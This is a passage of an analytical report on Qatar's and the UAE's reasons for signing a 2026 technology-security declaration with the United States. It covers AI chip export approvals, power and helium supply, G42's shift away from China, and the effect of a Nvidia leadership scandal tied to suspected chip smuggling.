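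The relationship causes political problems for Nvidia too. The Straits Times' *Nvidia unveils plans for AI factory build-out in Israel by 2030* (2026) noted that the expansion came amid calls for a boycott and criticism of the company's role during the war in Gaza.

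## Why did Qatar sign?

Qatar gave few public reasons for signing the declaration. The Qatari newspaper Al-Arab's *قطر تشارك في ملتقى مؤسسي مبادرة «باكس سيليكا»* (2026) reported that Ahmed bin Mohammed Al Sayed, the minister who had signed the Pax Silica Declaration in January, took part in the San Francisco ceremony. It summarised the San Francisco Declaration and listed the people he met in California, including Helberg, ministers and officials from four other signatories, Ruth Porat of Google, and executives from Mubadala and Temasek. Mubadala and Temasek are among the backers of the proposed Pax Silica investment fund, so the talks could plausibly have covered Qatari money for the fund.

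Qatar said much more when it joined Pax Silica in January. According to Qatar News Agency, membership would help the country become a regional and international hub for AI and advanced technology, diversify its economy and expand its partnerships in semiconductors, computing and cybersecurity. Al Sayed said the declaration would also make American supply chains more resilient and help US companies in Qatar grow. He hoped for "tangible and practical outcomes" but did not mention export licences. The commerce ministry's statement, *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026), gave the same reasons more briefly.

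The clearest reference to access came in a separate agreement, after the San Francisco signing and after Washington had announced the chips. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reported on 25 November that the two countries had signed an AI agreement and a memorandum on critical minerals around their annual strategic dialogue in Washington. One aim of the AI agreement is to make it easier to get advanced technologies, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026).

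### Gas money and a late start

Qatar is rich, but its government depends on oil and gas, which accounted for about four-fifths of the revenue in its 2025 budget. The country had planned to nearly double its exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) by around 2030, which would have raised its income without reducing this dependence. The 2026 war damaged its energy exports and showed how risky it is to rely on them.

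The government has been trying to attract other industries. At a technology conference in Doha in early 2026, the prime minister added $2 billion to a programme that invests in venture capital funds (Qatar Government Communications Office, *Prime Minister inaugurates Web Summit Qatar 2026*, 2026). Qatar also offered ten-year residency to entrepreneurs and senior executives. AI suits this strategy because a data centre needs a lot of energy and capital but few workers, and Qatar has only about three million people.

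Qatar started on AI later than its neighbours. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its main AI company, G42, was founded in 2018. Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed company, Humain, in May 2025, and Qatar launched its equivalent, Qai, that December. Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US 'Pax Silica' as it races to catch up* (2026) reported that Qatar had been slower than both neighbours but that its new technology company was now spending heavily on deals.

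Qatar was also falling further behind its neighbours in access to chips. In 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In the summer of 2026 Washington eased its export controls for the UAE. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, expected the change to strengthen the country's position as an AI hub. If Qatar had stayed out of a declaration that the UAE was signing, it would have risked looking like the less reliable partner while it waited for its own approval.

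### The security tie

Qatar, a small country between Saudi Arabia and Iran, also depends on the United States for its defence. It hosts Al Udeid, the largest American air base in the Middle East, but the base has not prevented attacks on the country.

In autumn 2025, weeks after an Israeli strike on Doha, Trump signed an executive order under which the United States would regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. In *Qatar Welcomes the Signing of the U.S. President's Executive Order* (2025), Qatar's foreign ministry welcomed the order as an important step for the defence partnership. But the order is weaker than a treaty because the Senate has not ratified it and a later president could revoke it.

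Qatar therefore has reason to give Washington other interests in its safety, such as data centres full of American chips and run by American companies. An attack on them would directly harm companies with a lot of influence in Washington, though their presence wouldn't oblige anyone to defend Qatar. No Qatari official has publicly given this as a reason for signing. I infer it from Qatar's situation, and I think the inference is fairly strong.

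### The approval for 300,000 chips

On 23 November, eight days after the signing, the Commerce Department announced that it had agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values them at tens of billions of dollars and divides them between two groups of users. The power figures below use the rate for Blackwell GPUs, 2 to 2.33 kilowatts each including cooling:

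| User | Maximum number of chips | Approximate power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qai, the state AI company | 100,000 | 200–233 megawatts |
| Data centres in Qatar operated by US companies | 200,000 | 400–467 megawatts |
| Total | 300,000 | 600–700 megawatts |

The department describes the second group as data centres "operated by" American companies, although Morningstar wrote "owned by". The difference matters to Qatari investors because an American cloud company could rent a building from a Qatari landlord and run the chips inside it, much as Nebius leases space from Mega Or in Israel. Qatar would then earn rent and sell electricity, while the American operator decided which customers could use the chips.

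The department did not name the American companies. Microsoft and Google are obvious candidates, since both already run cloud regions in Qatar.

The deal's security requirements cover who can enter the data centres and who can use the chips remotely. Operators must also verify who is renting the computing capacity, under "know your customer" rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the department's export controls, will monitor compliance.

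The department gave an end date but no annual quotas, delivery dates or chip models. The 300,000 is the most it will authorise and doesn't show how many chips have been ordered or received. To use the whole allowance by the end of 2028, Qatar would have to receive an average of about 12,000 chips a month.

Morningstar noted that the approval was larger than those for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which were for 35,000 chips each. Those approvals were for G42 and Humain, so the closest comparison is with Qai's 100,000 chips. That is still almost three times as many, but Qai's allowance runs for two years and the UAE has other ways to get American chips.

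The department linked the deal to Trump's visit to Doha in May 2025, when the two countries agreed on an economic partnership that Washington valued at $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual economic output. Its announcement mentions neither Pax Silica nor the San Francisco Declaration. The two governments had probably been negotiating for some time, since eight days is very short to settle security terms on this scale. Qatar's signature may have helped make the announcement possible, but it is unlikely to have started the negotiations.

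### Can Qatar power them?

Qatar has roughly 12 gigawatts of generating capacity, almost all of it gas-fired. Running 300,000 Blackwell GPUs would take 5 to 6 percent of that capacity, and Rubin GPUs would need more. But Qatar's commercial data centres probably use less than 100 megawatts in total, so the industry would have to grow at least sixfold in about two years to use the full allowance.

Fuel is the easy part. Running a 650-megawatt load all year takes:

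650 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 5.7 terawatt-hours

An efficient gas plant turns about 55 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so it would burn about 1 billion cubic metres of gas a year to supply this load. That is equivalent to about 0.7 million tonnes of LNG, or about 1 percent of the roughly 77 million tonnes Qatar exported each year before the war. At $10 per million British thermal units, a fairly ordinary price for LNG, Qatar would give up about $400 million a year in sales, far less than the tens of billions of dollars that the chips cost.

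Power stations and grid connections are harder to obtain quickly. Air conditioning drives Qatar's electricity demand, which is more than twice as high on a hot summer afternoon as in winter. The grid has plenty of spare capacity in winter, but data centres run all year and need the most cooling in summer. A new 2.4-gigawatt gas plant at Ras Abu Fontas, south of Doha, should help, but it is due to open in stages around 2028 and 2029, which is late for chips that must arrive by the end of 2028.

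### Qai and Qatar's money

Qatar's other major asset is capital. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), its sovereign wealth fund, manages more than $500 billion. It has bought stakes in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in Elon Musk's xAI. In 2025 it also agreed to fund data centres with the American investment firm Blue Owl. These minority investments give Qatar industry contacts and a share of the profits, but no control over the companies' technology.

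Qai belongs to the QIA and is meant to build and run AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. When it launched in December 2025, it announced a $20 billion joint venture with Brookfield, a Canadian investment company that owns power plants, data centres and other infrastructure. Brookfield brings the experience in building such projects that Qai lacks.

The venture's $20 billion is about what Qai's share of the chips would cost. Estimates for Nvidia's plan in Israel work out to $125,000 to $150,000 per GPU, including the surrounding systems, so 100,000 GPUs would cost $12.5 billion to $15 billion. But the venture also plans to invest outside Qatar, and the $20 billion is a target that may take years to spend.

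Even a successful Qai would not replace gas. Suppose that it installs all 100,000 GPUs, rents out 70 percent of their time and charges $3 per GPU-hour:

100,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 × $3 ≈ $1.8 billion a year

Before Qai paid for chips, power or staff, this revenue would equal about 4 percent of the roughly $42 billion that the 2025 budget expected from oil and gas. The GPUs would also lose much of their value within a few years. The stronger economic argument is that local computing capacity could attract other businesses, but that benefit is harder to estimate and far from certain.

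Washington wants Qatari capital for more than data centres. When Qatar joined Pax Silica, Helberg spoke of joint investment in critical minerals and logistics, and Al Sayed met the head of the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that invests abroad. The two men met again at the June summit, according to the Qatari Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Minister of State for Foreign Trade Affairs Participates in Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The November memorandum encourages joint investment in mining, Arab News reported. The QIA made a similar investment in 2024, putting $180 million into TechMet, a minerals company in which the DFC already held a stake.

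### Helium

Qatar also supplies helium, which chip factories need. Before the war it produced about a third of the world's helium, second only to the United States.

Factories use helium mainly to control the temperature of silicon wafers. To carve circuits, a machine bombards a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas, inside a vacuum chamber. This heats the wafer, and small differences in temperature can make the circuits uneven. The wafer rests on a cooled plate, but the two surfaces touch at only a few points, and almost no heat crosses the gaps in a vacuum. The machine therefore feeds a little helium into the gaps to carry heat to the plate. Helium conducts heat far better than most gases and does not react with the silicon.

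Engineers also use helium to find leaks in vacuum equipment, because its tiny atoms escape through holes too small for other gases. Hydrogen conducts heat better than helium but is flammable and reactive. Factories can replace helium with other gases in some steps and recycle part of what they use, but they can't easily do without it.

Qatar's helium is a by-product of its LNG production. The gas from its main field contains only about 0.04 percent helium, too little to be worth extracting alone. But methane becomes liquid at about −162°C and helium only at −269°C, so when a plant liquefies natural gas, the helium remains a gas that the plant can collect and purify. If LNG production stops, so does helium production. Customers can't stockpile much helium because the liquid slowly warms and boils off, usually within several weeks of leaving the plant.

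This gives Qatar a real place in the chip supply chain, particularly for South Korea, which has bought more than half of its helium from Qatar in recent years. The Peninsula's *US says Qatar to play central role in AI-era economic order* (2026) reported that Washington valued Qatar's resilient supply chains and its energy and technology investments. But helium is a weak bargaining tool. Withholding it would hurt South Korean and Taiwanese factories before it hurt the United States, which produces more helium than Qatar. It would also delay the chips Qatar is trying to buy.

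## Why did the UAE sign?

When the UAE signed the declaration, it already had better legal access to American AI chips than Qatar was about to receive. Since July 2026, its government and its main AI company, G42, had been able to import these chips without individual licences. Signing may have helped the UAE keep this access, because G42's permission was due to expire in April 2027.

Emirati officials explained their thinking most fully earlier in the year. On 14 January, when the UAE joined Pax Silica, its ambassador to Washington spoke of trust, safeguards and "shared standards" (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, 2026). He was blunter in a May speech, saying that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He compared joining Pax Silica to the UAE's decision to quit OPEC, the oil exporters'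 group, after nearly 60 years. He said both were choices by a country that now gets less than a quarter of its GDP from energy.

Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister of state who signed in January, described Pax Silica in June as a practical framework for the two countries' ambitions. He promised to support it with investments and shared projects, according to Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Al Otaiba talked openly about chips, a subject Israeli and Qatari officials mostly avoided. In his May speech, he announced that the first batch of chips for the country's new AI campus had arrived.

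### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

The UAE had made its main choice between American and Chinese technology well before Pax Silica existed. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In its early years, it used Huawei equipment, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, and invested in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials worried that G42 could pass US technology to China. In January 2024, the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to the company.

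By then G42 was already reducing its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". A few weeks later the company said it had sold its Chinese investments. But according to press reports in 2024, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, was taking over G42's China-focused fund, so the break may have been less complete than G42's statements suggested.

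Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which the companies developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

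G42 has since gone further by piloting what it calls a Common Operating Picture, a system that lets American officials see how it uses its US chips. The software cryptographically tracks every workload on a cluster, down to the tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes), and checks who is using the machines. Helberg has welcomed it as a voluntary step. The system should make it much harder to secretly move chips or rent them out, though a Chinese customer hiding behind a respectable front company might still pass the identity check.

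This is a much clearer trade of Chinese links for American chips than anything in the San Francisco Declaration. The Commerce Department did not authorise a large direct purchase by G42 until November 2025, almost two years after Xiao's interview.

### The 5-gigawatt campus

The United States and the UAE made a similar bargain in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The data centres belong to Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

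The centrepiece of the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership is a planned 5-gigawatt campus on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says G42 will build it and several American companies will help operate it. The computing capacity is reserved for American hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other approved cloud providers. The UAE supplies the land, the power and much of the money, but it can't freely decide who uses the machines.

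The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The Straits Times puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion. A gigawatt could power 430,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs, which works out to $60,000 to $70,000 per GPU. That is about half of what the estimates for Nvidia's plan in Israel imply, but the two figures probably don't cover the same things.

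Reuters reported in May 2025 that the preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would install the rest in their own data centres in the country. At the rate for Blackwell GPUs, that means:

G42: 100,000 chips ≈ 200–233 megawatts a year

American companies: 400,000 chips ≈ 800–933 megawatts a year

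One year's chips would therefore be enough to fill Stargate UAE. But this was a draft, and the US rule that now governs the shipments sets no numerical quota for either group.

Location is part of the campus's appeal. The Commerce Department noted that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for fast responses from a data centre there. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that Xiao has presented AI services as a possible export business for the country. For a government that wants to depend less on oil, such exports probably matter more than the chips themselves.

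The full campus would need an enormous amount of electricity. If it drew 5 gigawatts all year, it would use:

5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 terawatt-hours

The UAE's only nuclear power station, Barakah, generates about 40 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the country's electricity. The plan is to combine nuclear, solar and gas power.

### How much of it exists

Only a small part of the campus was near completion when the UAE signed the declaration:

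| Stage | Capacity or chips | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE | May 2025 |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 | November 2025 |
| Delivered | A first batch, with no number given | 8 May 2026 |
| Exempted from licensing | Chips for the government, G42 and eight American companies, with no number given | 10 July 2026 |
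| Working | First 200 megawatts still "expected" to operate in 2026 | 26 October 2026 |

*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports the authorisation for 35,000 GB300s, a version of Blackwell. If that number refers to single GPUs, they would need 70 to 82 megawatts, less than half of the first phase's 200 megawatts. To use the rest, G42 would have to rely on the later exemption, or its American partners would have to bring their own chips.

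The opening date has been vague for some time. In May Al Otaiba said the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", and in September The Straits Times reported that they were still due by the end of the year. It also reported that the UAE would probably spread the later phases over several sites because of Iranian attacks, although G42 said work was progressing as planned.

The UAE has other sources of compute besides the campus. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips and had licences to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. A GB300 GPU does common AI calculations about eight times as fast as an A100, so those licences may cover only about 7,500 physical GPUs.

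### Licence-free until April

The rule that freed the UAE's main buyers from individual licences took effect on 10 July 2026. The US export regulations sort countries into groups, and a country's group determines which exceptions its buyers can use. The Commerce Department moved the UAE into group A:5, which is largely NATO members and other close allies. The UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Israel is not in the group, although it helped to found Pax Silica.

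The new status did not exempt every Emirati buyer from the licence requirement. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires licences for AI chips sent to the UAE, with some exceptions. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, are exempt, but state-owned companies are not. The exempt companies are G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American firms with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, still needs licences, but the department intends to review its applications favourably.

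The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. Under the rule, both are expected to become "U.S. companies" by then, and if they don't, they must apply to keep their status. The eight American firms have no such deadline. Microsoft or OpenAI could therefore keep receiving chips while G42 had to ask for permission again.

The rule's explanatory text doesn't specify how an Abu Dhabi company would become American. It might mean reincorporating, moving the headquarters or selling a controlling stake. Days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. A small sale would leave Sheikh Tahnoun in control and might not satisfy Washington.

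The department did not list Pax Silica among its reasons for the upgrade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the defence partnership, the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI campus with investment in American data centres. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that G42's deals with Nvidia are based on agreements the two governments had already made. This suggests the UAE would have received its chips without the November signature.

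### Helping to write the rules

The Emirati argument for joining early is that countries that help build the technology also help shape its rules. Nofar Ramoul made this argument three days after the signing in an Al Bayan column, *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة* (2026). She wrote that the next stage would be a negotiation over which technologies deserve protection and on what conditions equipment, knowledge and capital can move. A country that took part could influence those decisions, which would affect its companies whether or not it did.

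Ramoul thinks the UAE has the assets to gain influence. Emirati companies run ports around the world, which matters more now that the declaration counts ports as critical infrastructure. In October 2025, before Pax Silica began, the UAE's state investment company ADQ also committed $600 million to a $1.8 billion critical minerals consortium with the American investment firm Orion and the US International Development Finance Corporation.

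The UAE has already tried to shape the rules at least once. At the June summit, according to Middle East AI News, it proposed a platform for Pax Silica that would let members verify where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. That sounds a lot like the system G42 is piloting at home. If Pax Silica adopted something similar, G42 would already comply, while competitors elsewhere would have to build or buy a system. The proposed working group on SI security and resilience would be the natural place for the UAE to push for it.

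Joining early also gave the UAE a lead over Saudi Arabia, its main regional competitor in AI. In January, Helberg said talks on Saudi membership were in the "early stages", according to The National (2026). Al Hajeri stressed that the UAE had been among the first countries invited, Dubai Eye reported.

But influence over Pax Silica does not extend to American export controls. The Commerce Department wrote the July rule, including the April deadline, and can rewrite the rule without asking the other signatories.

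### Protecting what it had

A more defensive motive fits the November signing better. The UAE had joined Pax Silica in January and made its proposal in June, so it didn't need a second, overlapping text to take part in the rule-writing. But G42's deadline was less than five months away, and refusing to sign a declaration on protecting sensitive technology could have made the UAE look half-hearted and weakened the case for trusting G42 with that technology.

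The procedure for keeping G42's status strengthens this motive. If the company has to apply, the commerce secretary will decide in consultation with the president's national security adviser and the secretary of state, whose department runs Pax Silica. The same procedure applies to other Emirati companies that want to join the list, so the UAE has a reason to sign beyond protecting G42's status.

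The declaration also helps the UAE defend its new status in group A:5. Other members can cite their membership in export control regimes as evidence that they take diversion seriously. The UAE can't, but it can now cite a signed commitment to strengthen its enforcement. This is much weaker evidence than membership in a regime, but still of some use in an argument with Congress.

The UAE does face such arguments. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked the July rule on the day it appeared. She warned that technology could be diverted to China, and said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule left no room for further debate about G42 within the administration. The April deadline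 could reopen that debate, and the scandal at Nvidia has since given new arguments to supporters of tighter chip controls in Congress.

No Emirati official has publicly said that the UAE signed to protect G42. Even if the Commerce Department extends the company's exemption in April, it will be hard to give the declaration much credit, since the UAE's role in the war and its investments in the United States are both stronger reasons to extend it.

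## How did the Nvidia crisis affect the region's plans?

The crisis at Nvidia did little visible damage to the chip plans of Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, was out as chief executive for eleven days in November 2026. Washington announced Qatar's chips on the day he returned, and Nvidia announced Israel's a week later. The scandal behind his resignation may matter for longer, because it involved suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, a risk that also worries American officials when they license chips for the Gulf.

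### From the first report to Huang's return

According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence agencies believed the businesswoman Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. She had run Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company and a large Nvidia customer. She is not related to Jensen Huang, but the newspaper reported that the two were close.

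Jensen Huang maintained for 13 months that the relationship was purely business. Business Standard's *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026), a reprint of the Times's reconstruction, says he admitted an affair to Nvidia's general counsel on the weekend of 7–8 November. The board opened an investigation that Sunday. Huang resigned after further revelations about his private life, and on 12 November Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive.

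Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares opened 12 to 14 percent lower that morning but were down only about 4 percent by midday. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reported that they lost 12.75 percent over the five trading days to 13 November, while the main American indexes rose. The shares had already been falling from a record in October, so the scandal probably doesn't account for all of the loss.

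The ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on Sunday 15 November, while Nvidia was looking for a permanent successor to Jensen Huang. By then Elon Musk and more than 158,000 others had signed an open letter asking the board to reinstate him, according to *Musk, tech leaders back Jensen Huang* (Arab News, 2026). The following week the new chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to do so. Days later, on 23 November, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the board had reversed its position. Nvidia said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

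### What is known about Megaspeed

The US government has confirmed that it is investigating Megaspeed but has published no findings. The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) says the Commerce Department began looking into possible export violations in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents inspected the company alongside Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation. As of 11 November, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

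*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from the Ministry of Home Affairs, describes Singapore's own case. Police suspected several companies of making false declarations when they bought servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere. In February 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. They never investigated her for espionage. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

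Jensen Huang has admitted the relationship and apologised, but this is not an admission that he helped Megaspeed get chips or knew of any smuggling. The spying claim is also unproven. In *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*, published by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters said it could not verify the press reports. Two of its sources said US agencies were still trying to establish Alice Huang's relationship with China's Ministry of State Security, and that she had probably shared information without being a trained spy. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

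Some of the accounts are hard to reconcile. Nvidia said in early November that investigators had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the smuggling claims the year before, yet the Justice Department was still pursuing a criminal case. Business Standard says Nvidia kept doing business with Megaspeed after October 2025, although the official "no sell" date was four months before that. Both the report and the date could be correct if the later dealings were not sales.

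Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, that would be about 120,000 GPUs, more than the 100,000 chips Washington has approved for Qatar's state AI company, Qai.

The declaration asks each government to strengthen enforcement of its own policies, so a country can sign it and still decline to enforce another country's export controls. Singapore's ministry wrote on 12 November that the country does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, though it acts when companies break Singaporean law to get round them. Singapore signed the declaration three days later. Qatar or the UAE could take the same position, which helps explain why Washington puts its security terms into the chip approvals themselves.

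### Who gets scarce chips

An export licence allows Nvidia to ship chips to a buyer but does not require it to. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia decides whose orders to fill first. A buyer who has dealt personally with its chief executive might reasonably worry about a successor's priorities.

Countries like Qatar are fairly small customers for Nvidia. Its data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026). The Commerce Department values Qatar's entire allowance, which runs through 2028, at tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia could therefore supply Qatar without much strain, but it would also lose little by filling the big American cloud companies' orders first.

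Analysts disagreed about how much Huang's departure would change. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, warned that it might slow negotiations over computing facilities in the Gulf. Linda Sui of Smart Analytics Global expected existing partnerships to survive largely intact. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its contracts, pay more attention to checks on how buyers use the chips, and make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

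On 30 November Nvidia made a splashy announcement of more than 200,000 GPUs for Israel. But Huang had returned a week earlier, and Winter-Levy had been describing Nvidia without him. The prediction about checks has held up better. Nvidia has created a board committee on national security and export control and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Buyers in Doha or Abu Dhabi may now have to satisfy Nvidia's lawyers as well as the Commerce Department's.

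Delivery schedules are mostly private, so outsiders would struggle to notice if Nvidia had moved a Gulf customer down the queue. EconoTimes reported on 19 November that Nvidia had disclosed no changes to its deals.

### Huang's influence in Washington

Huang and the Gulf governments both wanted Washington to let Nvidia sell chips to the Gulf. Huang also had unusually good access to Trump. In November 2025 Trump hosted him at an investment forum with the Saudi crown prince, and hours later the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain. Officials had been working on the licences for months, so the timing doesn't prove that Huang's lobbying produced them.

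In The National's *Gulf business leaders rally behind Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026), Hussain Sajwani, the founder of the Dubai developer Damac, and the Saudi investor Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed responded to Huang's possible departure by saying that losing him would be a mistake. Cabral (2026), in *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game*, reported that analysts thought AI diplomacy might become tricky without him. Mohammed Soliman, who also commented on G42's deals, thought the overall direction would stay the same but that the relationship would lose its main driver.

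The Commerce Department announced Qatar's approval on the day of Huang's reinstatement, so officials must have completed it before he returned. He might have lobbied for it earlier, but he did not need to be running Nvidia for the final stage.

Al-Monitor's *What Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia means for Middle East* (2026) says Huang's return restores an influential advocate for the company's ambitions in the region. He may be more cautious than before, because the board's investigation continues and he could find it harder to oppose senior officials on export rules after they helped clear the way for his return.

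### Licences after a smuggling case

Hancock wrote that Gulf governments were more immediately concerned about whether the scandal would make Washington reluctant to approve more exports. The Times reported in mid-November that administration officials were reconsidering the rules on AI exports. In Congress, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, called for new chip controls. One of the proposed bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The UAE could probably accept that, since it made a similar proposal to Pax Silica in June.

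The scandal also put the Commerce Department under pressure. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) summarises American press reports that the department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments present the handover of the case as an ordinary next step. According to Business Standard, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that the Treasury had spent months urging Commerce to do more to keep American technology out of China. Such criticism gives officials a reason to be careful with the next large licence, whoever the buyer is.

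Yet the department announced Qatar's approval ten days later. The deal came with rules on remote users and on checking customers' identities. These rules address the weakness at issue in the Megaspeed case, which is that a company may acquire chips legally and then let the wrong people have them. It is unclear whether the scandal made the terms stricter.

Washington tightened one rule on 19 November, restricting remote access to stop users getting round American controls through data centres abroad. Officials had probably begun drafting the restrictions well before Huang resigned. Bessent said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to an Associated Press report that Broadband Breakfast carried on 21 November. In early December Congress was still debating whether to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill.

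### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips. It has put money into Nebius and Crusoe, two of the four partners in the Israeli plan, and into OpenAI, which will use the Stargate UAE cluster. An investment from Nvidia gives a young cloud company cash and makes lenders more willing to finance its data centres, which the company then fills with Nvidia's processors. A more cautious board could have slowed these investments, which would have affected projects in the region even if they had the licences they needed.

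The forecasts from mid-November were mainly about contracts, diplomacy and licences. There has been no obvious sign of a retreat since then, and the announcement of 30 November included Nebius and Crusoe. The fall in Nvidia's shares probably matters little to these plans, because the company can pay for such investments from its sales. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter.

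### Did the crisis influence the signing?

The crisis probably did not influence the decision to sign. It is unclear when Helberg set the date of the Founders Retreat, but ministers from ten governments could hardly have arranged to meet in San Francisco and agreed a text in the three days after Huang resigned. Euronews was already reporting European resistance to the new phase of Pax Silica on 12 November, so governments must have seen the proposals before then.

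The Times's report of 29 October could a little more plausibly have influenced the declaration, as 17 days is long enough to change the wording of a draft. The passage on hostile actors who steal or illegally receive technology would suit a government embarrassed by a smuggling case. But the drafters already had reason to think of diversion before the scandal, because Washington had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and the original Pax Silica Declaration referred to "undue access, influence, or control".

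The crisis could still have made it more awkward to pull out, though none of the three countries had shown any sign of wanting to. A Gulf government that refused that weekend to sign a pledge to protect sensitive technology would have invited questions about its own controls.

### How much depends on Nvidia

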